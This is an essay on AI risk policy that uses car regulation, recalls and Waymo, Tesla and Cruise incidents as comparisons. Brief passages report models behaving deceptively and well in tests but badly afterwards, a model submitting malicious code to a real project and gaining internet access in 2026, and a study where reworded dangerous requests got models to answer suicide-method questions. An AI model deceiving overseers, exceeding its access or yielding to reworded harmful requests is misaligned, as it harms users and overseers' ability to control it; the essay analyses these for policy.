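Narayanan and Kapoor also give catastrophe lower priority. They expect AI to be like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over decades while people stayed in charge. Their argument does not depend on the companies' motives.

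Narayanan and Kapoor also define "speculative" more carefully than most critics. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and the 2 percent reflected poor measurements, which further observation improved. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

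"AI as Normal Technology" classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues something its makers did not intend and causes a disaster, as a speculative risk, like a possible asteroid strike. The paper argues that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off long before anyone let it run anything important. It concludes that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment.

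Despite that ranking, they want governments to fund research into the uncertain risks and to build resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They favour "no regret" measures that would be useful whoever turns out to be right, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because one leak or failure could then affect everybody.

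The asteroid is a strange example to use in arguing that speculative risks should have low priority, since astronomers responded to a 2 percent chance of impact by pointing telescopes at it. It's also unclear how researchers could make comparable observations of misalignment. A model might behave well in a test and badly afterwards, and some leading models have already behaved deceptively. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem that better testing will keep in check. They may be right, but their opponents dispute this.

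### How much of the harm can anyone count?

Present harms are real, but they are harder to measure than the argument implies. Congress had a national count of road deaths in 1966, and no comparable count exists for AI. Raji and colleagues began with more than 800 incidents in a database compiled by journalists, and kept 283 in which the technology itself had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that databases like this contain whatever made the news. Such databases are good evidence that AI fails in many ways, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

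It can also be hard to establish that a product caused a harm. When a wheel comes off a car, an investigator can usually connect it to the crash. But after years of study, researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Harm from some AI products will be easy to trace, as with the wheel, but harm from others, including chatbots that people confide in, will be hard to establish, as with social media.

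The premise about known remedies also holds for some products but not others. Raji and colleagues show that American law offers several remedies for software that fails at its job. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Warranty law requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose, although buyers recover little more than the price. Recalls can work too. In 2014 Nest recalled a smoke alarm because a feature for silencing it with a wave of the hand could switch it off by accident.

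Raji and colleagues write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." That authority is much harder to find when a product works roughly as its maker intended. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal teenager has not malfunctioned the way a smoke alarm does when it fails to sound. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, and experts disagree about what the safer design would be.

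Kroll and colleagues are more cautious about remedies than Raji and colleagues. They warn that audits and documentation can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they quote from the accounting scholar Michael Power. For example, a safety test has no effect if managers ship a product that fails it.

### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the fullest case that attention is limited. The four AI researchers, one of them a Google vice president, write that governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have budgets, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. They note that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids because it has more urgent problems.

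It is hard to deny that attention is limited, but that doesn't show what attention to catastrophe displaces. A frightening headline about AI might distract a reader from biased hiring software, but it might equally distract them from football news and leave them more worried about AI in general.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that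 only the topic would differ between groups.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
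| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

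Only one of the effects on views of immediate harm was negative, though all of them should be if worry about catastrophe crowded out other worries. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants also consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

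The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the diversion claim, but most critics are worried about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi measured what the public thought after reading five headlines. They did not study legislators, regulators or research funders. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk as serious, whereas a committee with time for one bill has to choose. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction, contrasting the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

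Swoboda and colleagues examine the institutional version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They divide it into four claims: that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each claim, they ask whether the effect is occurring, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

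Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bigoted material from training data may help with discrimination but do nothing about loss of control.

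One of the co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the arguments can be judged on their merits. A bigger weakness is that the evidence shows politicians giving present harms some attention but can't show whether they would have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nobody seems to have measured that, so the institutional claim is neither proven nor disproven.

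The charge that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies is also weaker than it looks, because companies can benefit from a focus on present harms too. A company may benefit if investors think its product is powerful enough to end the world. But Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Nvidia's chief executive has made a similar argument. A company may prefer to discuss the future if it faces lawsuits over its chatbot, and the present if it faces limits on its next model. Each side can point to executives who benefit from the other's position, but those benefits don't make the position any more or less likely to be true.

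### Where the choice is false, and where it isn't

American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the two sides are wasting effort fighting each other, because many rules would reduce both kinds of risk. In red-teaming, for example, testers try to make a model misbehave, which can show both whether it produces abusive text and whether it gives out dangerous information. They add that once a law exists for present harms, legislators can amend it to cover future ones instead of starting again, and that fear of catastrophe brings in supporters of regulation who don't much care about privacy or discrimination.

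In February 2026 PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, marched in London with Pull the Plug and other groups concerned with existing harms. People affected by AI systems spoke at the march (PauseAI, 2026). The organisers' retrospective, *One year of PauseAI UK*, calls the two interests "historically opposed" and says both groups were represented in equal numbers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that extinction messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that worries about jobs, relationships and mental health can build demand for wider rules. On that view, even people who fear extinction most should often campaign on other issues.

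Other rules do force a choice between present and future harms, most clearly rules on freely published, or open, models. Restricting these models might stop a dangerous system from spreading beyond anyone's control. But Richards and colleagues warn that it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Tokson and colleagues note that some rules on present harms might discourage open models, which they consider an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor want more open models because they fear concentrated power. They call the tension inescapable and doubt that compromise will work. A legislature voting on open models can't satisfy both sides, and has to form some view of how likely the catastrophe is.

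### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

Recalls and lawsuits depend on learning from failure. After someone is hurt in a car, an engineer can find the cause and make the next car safer for others. Swoboda and colleagues note that if a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly, and a recall would be impossible afterwards.

Richards and colleagues reply that there would be warnings. AI depends on people to mine metals, build power stations and make chips, so it could not do without them until machines ran the whole economy. That would take a long time, and people could halt the process at many points. Their argument is reassuring only if people recognise the warnings. GM's engineers had years of reports about stalling cars but treated stalling as a matter of customer convenience rather than safety.

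Some people think the size of the possible loss settles the matter. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100 lives. The second reduces the chance that all eight billion people die by one in ten million. Multiplying the number of lives by the change in probability gives the second programme's expected benefit:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 lives

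By this measure the second programme is eight times better, although it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. The two programmes would be equal if the reduction were one in 80 million.

Safety regulators routinely do similar sums, so this argument shouldn't be dismissed as a trick. A 10-dollar part fitted to a million cars also gives each driver only a very small reduction in risk. But unlike with speculative future harms, regulators can use crash records to estimate roughly how large that reduction is.

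Narayanan and Kapoor press this objection. An insurer can estimate crash risk from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past cases or precise model to use, and their guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. If the second programme's true effect is a tenth of the estimate, its expected benefit falls to 80 lives, which is less than the first programme's.

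In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) thinks governments have to work with rough numbers, since doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the Challenger disaster. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. Price is right that the managers should have listened to even a rough warning, but the example also shows that informed people's figures can differ by a factor of 1,000. An error of that size in the calculation above would change 800 lives to 800,000, or to less than one.

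The policy might also make things worse. Suppose there is a 55 percent chance that the second programme reduces the risk by one in ten million, and a 45 percent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then only 80 lives. This scenario is plausible, since Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI to a few companies would increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Estimating how bad extinction would be doesn't help determine whether a policy raises or lowers the risk.

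Another problem is that a large enough possible loss can justify almost anything. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Some philosophers count everyone who might live in the future. If that is a hundred trillion people, reducing the risk of losing them all by one in a trillion is worth as much as saving 100 lives for certain, even though no one can tell such a small reduction from zero.

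Price answers that the risks people claim for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. This answers only part of the objection, because the choice between programmes depends on how much difference each would make, and a particular law may make very little difference to a large risk.

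Price's own principle is more modest than the calculation. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. He uses the principle against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The objection works well because the editors could not have been anywhere near certain enough to rule out a risk that small. The principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend on it or which rules would help.

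### What the history of products supports

Car regulation seems at first to support giving present harms priority. Congress acted in 1966 in response to road deaths that officials had counted for decades. Doctors had been asking for padded dashboards for years before that, with much less effect.

But the law Congress passed addresses future harms. It defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk", and it lets the regulator act without waiting for each death. In the Wheels case, the judges asked how many wheels had failed, and the government did not have to show that each failure had hurt somebody. NHTSA justified its airbag rule with a forecast about cars that nobody had built. Drug regulation goes even further in anticipating harm, and Congress tightened it after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly in other countries.

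NHTSA could estimate what an airbag would do because it had records of thousands of people hitting dashboards. Predictions of human extinction have no comparable records to draw on. Product law is often used to prevent more injuries of a known kind, but much less often to prevent the first injury of a new kind.

Nader pressed for safer car designs but opposed seat-belt laws, and his opposition probably led to many deaths. He held back those laws by arguing against them, rather than by distracting people from them with his focus on design. States could still pass belt laws as dashboards became safer.

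NHTSA's later history should worry people who expect rules on present harms to lead to rules on future ones. The agency had the power to address both from the start, but it shifted towards recalls because courts trusted its evidence of failed parts more than its predictions. An AI regulator that Congress sets up to deal with documented injuries could easily make the same shift, even if the law also lets it act on predicted harms.

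### "Speculative" after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute later reported that no harm had resulted. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Critics have used "speculative" for a whole chain of events in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, they cannot stop it, and very many people die. The first step has now happened, so it is wrong to call the entire chain imaginary. But the incidents don't prove that extinction is coming, because nobody has observed the other two steps.

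The incidents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of an observation that should change the estimate. They can fairly say that the July failure came to light during a test, where they expect such failures to appear. Their opponents can reply that a test isn't supposed to reach a stranger's software project, and that the paperclip robot was meant to fail somewhere harmless.

The incidents also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. An attack on a stranger's software is a present harm, or a near miss, and also evidence about future harms. Kroll and colleagues, who dismiss talk of extinction, want organisations to study near misses as carefully as accidents and to protect employees who report them. Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reporting and whistleblower protection among their no-regret policies. A legislature could require both without first deciding whether superintelligence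 is possible.

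## What has car regulation made of cars driven by AI?

The comparison with defective products is literal for cars driven by AI, because the trained AI system is part of a product that has had a federal regulator since 1966. In a Tesla using Autopilot, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. A robotaxi run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has no human driver.

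NHTSA has no standard for how well software drives. Its standards cover parts such as brakes, seat belts and steering columns, so a company can certify a car as compliant without showing that it can handle a junction. The agency has mostly used its power to act on defects instead. California also requires robotaxi companies to hold a state permit.

### When the defect is a way of driving

In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. No part had failed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars not to hold up buses, and that design caused no problem of this kind until an update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and made it drive on.

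On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software had wrongly registered a side impact, so the car then pulled over, as it usually should after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Both are design defects, shared by every car running the same software. The rule from the Wheels case still fits them fairly well, because it depends on how often something fails, not on why. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations over the school buses, and the police didn't need to read any code to issue them.

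### Autopilot and the driver who stops watching

Autopilot's defect was in how the software supervised the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot had crashed at scenes with stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

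Investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of those frontal crashes. In 59 of them, it would have been visible for at least five seconds, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels more than 500 feet. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for paying attention.

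Tesla held that the driver is responsible at all times, but NHTSA treated inattention as foreseeable misuse, like the overloading in the Wheels case. In its *EA22002 Close Resume*, the agency blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency could also point to safer designs from other makers, which let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed, while Autopilot resisted the driver and switched its steering off. It also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that nobody needs to drive.

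Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) defines the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" and records that the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

Tesla sent the repair to the cars as a software update, so nobody had to visit a dealer. The update added larger warnings, stricter checks on drivers' attention and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for those who repeatedly ignored its warnings. By January 2026 it had reached 2,007,492 cars, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is 98.8 percent of the recalled cars, compared with an average of 61 percent for recalls by major carmakers.

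But installing a remedy doesn't guarantee that it cures the defect. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. One of the changes was meant to help drivers who accidentally switched off the automated steering and didn't notice. Owners of cars already on the road had to find this change in a menu and turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA also told Tesla in its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) that testers who covered the cabin camera found no difference in when the warnings began.

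We can't tell from twenty crashes how well the update worked, because nobody can count the crashes it prevented. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with and without the update. The engineer Steven Shladover, in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, thought the update was too weak. He wanted Tesla to watch drivers' eyes with infrared cameras and to block Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, both of which would have been harder to ignore than a bigger warning.

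In the Benavides case, a jury also considered Autopilot's design. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla ran through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's braking, and he accepted blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami still held Tesla 33 percent responsible. Its share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

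A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find, and the jury saw it. In other cases such data helps the company. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman, the driver told police that the self-driving software had been on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that investigators found within weeks that the driver had pushed the accelerator all the way down. Toyota's drivers and engineers argued for years over the same question of whether the driver or the car was responsible.

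### Who tells the regulator about a crash?

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report individual crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving had been running within 30 seconds of impact. Ordinary early-warning reports, by contrast, mostly give totals. Reports made under the order supplied 510 of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot review, and outsiders can use the public list of crashes to check companies' safety claims.

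A company can report only the crashes it knows about. The data Tesla receives automatically comes mostly from crashes violent enough to fire an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags go off in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Many other carmakers hear of a crash only when a customer complains. A company with better data can therefore look more dangerous than one with worse data, and NHTSA avoided ranking makers by their number of reports.

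A company also has to tell regulators the truth about a crash. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video, but lawyers it hired to investigate found that a bad internet connection had interrupted some showings and that employees had not pointed out the dragging to officials.

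The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, about three weeks after the crash. The federal penalties, which came a year later, were $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine after Cruise admitted submitting a false report. These sums were trivial compared with the billions of dollars General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more harm to the company, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

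In 2025 NHTSA relaxed its reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The dispute over companies' data has continued. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "serious statistical problems" in the safety figures that Tesla publishes for its self-driving software.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026:

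| Filed | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Set off again while a school bus was still showing its red lights | Software update, complete before Waymo filed the recall |
| May 2026 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not always stop | Limits on driving in bad weather while Waymo developed a fix |
| July 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update, complete by June 29 |
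| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | No final fix by November 30; Waymo took the cars off freeways |
| November 2026 | Responded badly to police directing traffic by hand | Software update, complete by November 6 |

Waymo owns all its cars, so it has no other owners to notify and can finish a repair before it files the paperwork. It can also limit where its cars go while engineers look for a better fix, which a 1960s carmaker could not do with cars it had sold. NHTSA noted that Waymo responded to the flooding problem described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) by restricting driving in certain weather and updating its maps.

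Some repairs haven't lasted. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, some by passing between traffic cones. The company suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25 (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). Its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on November 5 (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). The next day, another drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic.

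The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second such pause of the year (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department acted on the risk to construction workers, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

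The school-bus problem also came back. On November 9 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the violations had happened after the company said it had finished the repair (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Federal investigators are separately looking into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

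The updates may still have helped, since the fleet has grown and the later incidents may have had different causes. But their effect is hard to test. Engineers can learn how much a stronger wheel will bear by loading it until it breaks. Replaying old incidents through retrained driving software tells them less, because the software may still fail at a new arrangement of cones. In a software recall, reaching every car is easier than making sure the fix works, so a high completion rate means much less than it did for Takata's airbags.

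### How much driving proves that a car is safe?

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of a failure on every mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record could be luck, so the useful question is how high p could be before so much luck became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent:

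(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 miles without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000 miles. The distance needed to show that a rate is below a given level, with the same confidence, is about 3 divided by that level. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this calculation to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that cars driven by AI would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show that their rate was below that level. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

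Injuries are much more common than deaths, so supporting a claim about them takes far less driving. Shladover puts the American average at one fatal crash for every 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash for every 61,000 hours. Multiplying each by three gives 10.8 million and 183,000 hours. If Waymo's 4,488 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would drive enough to support a claim about injury crashes in about four days and one about fatal crashes in about eight months, provided they had no such crashes in that time.

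The rule also depends on the product staying the same, but driving software changes. After the update behind the school-bus recall, a defect appeared that the miles driven before it could not have revealed. Older miles remain useful evidence, but each major change makes them less useful.

### What Waymo's 82 percent means

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Luck can't explain a difference that large. If human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes, Waymo's cars would have had 180. Random variation would usually move that number by no more than about 27 either way, so the reduction would still be between 79 and 85 percent.

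Waymo may well save lives, but its cars haven't yet driven enough miles to prove it. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have two or fewer about 43 percent of the time. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the end of 2025, though other drivers seem to have caused both crashes. Even if no one else has died, the 95 percent upper bound is about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the national rate.

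The 82 percent figure also depends on which human drivers Waymo uses for comparison. Its published method starts with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars in the places where Waymo operates. The company then adjusts for the parts of each city where its robotaxis drive most, and adds an allowance for crashes not reported to the police.

The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober adult in a new car would do better than that average, so the gap with robotaxis would be smaller. The average is still the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because drunk drivers are on its streets too, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

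NHTSA has estimated that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and allowing for them raises the human crash rate by nearly half. Without that allowance, Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to human drivers would fall only from 82 percent to about 74 percent.

Two other objections are harder to quantify. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and although outsiders can look up the crashes, they rely on the company for much of the mileage data. The figure also covers only the roads and weather in which Waymo chose to drive.

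The freeway ban can still be reasonable despite this. The test in product law is whether a particular danger was avoidable, so a carmaker with excellent brakes still has to fix faulty steering. Waymo seems to accept this. Its safety board decided to recall its cars over the school buses even after looking at how often human drivers pass buses illegally.

### Cummings's lessons from inside the regulator

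Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021. In her IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she drew five lessons from the job, some of which have held up better than others.

One of her points was that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes. That is true, but she also used it to question whether automated cars would be safer, and Waymo's injury record is now strong evidence that they can be. She also warned that AI fails in ways nobody predicts, such as "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)), so the school buses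 would be a better example today.

Cummings also argued that a statistical guess is a poor substitute for judgement. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn, but the other car went straight on and hit it. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus after its software had estimated the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary one. She concluded from these crashes that companies must keep updating their models as streets and vehicles change. Waymo's experience suggests that the updates need as much scrutiny as the original software.

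Her last lesson was about how robotaxis affect other road users. A robotaxi that stops when it can't work out what to do may protect its passengers, but when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection at the same time, they caused a huge traffic jam. A stopped car can also delay a fire engine. Waymo's 82 percent figure doesn't include these harms because they don't involve a crash.

Cummings opposed a ban on automated cars, and even a pause on AI. She wanted agencies to hire people who understand the technology, limit where it may operate and issue permits accordingly. California's freeway restriction is close to what she wanted. NHTSA, with its shrinking staff, has moved further from her approach.

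### Nader and the car without a steering wheel

In 2018 Congress considered but did not enact bills that would have let companies sell many thousands of automated cars a year without meeting every federal safety standard. In *Driverless-Car Legislation Is Unsafe at This Speed*, Nader (2018) objected that the industry was rushing to exempt itself from "existing and needed regulations". He pointed out that this reversed the situation of 1965, when he was urging carmakers to adopt proven safety devices faster.

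The companies reasonably complained that some standards assume a human driver. Mirrors, for example, are of no use in a car that nobody is driving. The law already allowed exemptions for up to 2,500 cars a year per maker, usually if the maker showed that its design was as safe as the standard required.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put the first of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it meets every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to the car (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). A car with no steering column, for example, easily meets the steering-column standard. If the agency accepts Tesla's reasoning, manufacturers could get much of what the 2018 bills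 offered without asking for an exemption.

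## Can a general-purpose AI model be tested and recalled like a car?

Car regulation relies on tests before sale and recalls afterwards. Driving software does one job, on public streets where police can see its failures, whereas the model behind ChatGPT helps people with tasks as different as writing essays, writing computer code and coping with grief, mostly in private. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw a bad version much faster than a carmaker can repair a car. OpenAI withdrew one in April 2025. Testing a chatbot is harder than testing a car, because nobody can yet say which untested conversations a test result covers.

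### Why a crash test predicts other crashes

A laboratory can crash a few cars into barriers and learn about thousands of other crashes, because physics links speed, structure and injury. A car's energy of motion grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 20 miles an hour has only 44 percent of the energy it has at 30. Suppose again that the front crumples by two feet in a 30-mile-an-hour crash and a belted passenger feels a force of about 15 times their body weight. If the front resists with a steady force, it will crumple by about 11 inches at 20 miles an hour, and the passenger will feel the same force as at 30. Sensors in the crash-test dummy record the loads on the head and chest, and decades of injury research connect those loads to broken bones and brain damage.

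A car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should withstand one at any lower speed. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that AI testing has no comparable theory for predicting from one test how a model will do in other cases. Nobody knows which features of a question determine whether a model answers it safely, so a good score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) guarantees little about how the model will answer the next question.

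Researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a published benchmark. A model passes by refusing to help. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing only details such as capital letters, punctuation and the polite opening, and gave every version to 11 models. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the wording. For Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by up to 20 points, or 32 of the 160 requests. Another model refused a question about suicide methods in one wording and answered it in another.

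The experiment is good evidence that a single benchmark score can mislead. It is weaker evidence about the best current models, because the 11 models tested were fairly small and none was among the most capable even in 2025. Some of the variation may also have come from the AI judge.

### Car tests have gaps too

Passing a faster crash test does not always mean a car will protect people in a slower crash. NHTSA estimates that airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children or people not wearing a seat belt.

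Carmakers also design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a testing body that insurers fund, began crashing cars so that only the driver's front corner hit the barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. Four years later the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating.

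AI tests don't have to be perfect to be as useful as car tests. But when the passenger's corner of the car collapsed, engineers could see what was missing and knew how to add it. A developer whose model fails on capital letters can train it on more such examples, but won't know what else will cause the same failure.

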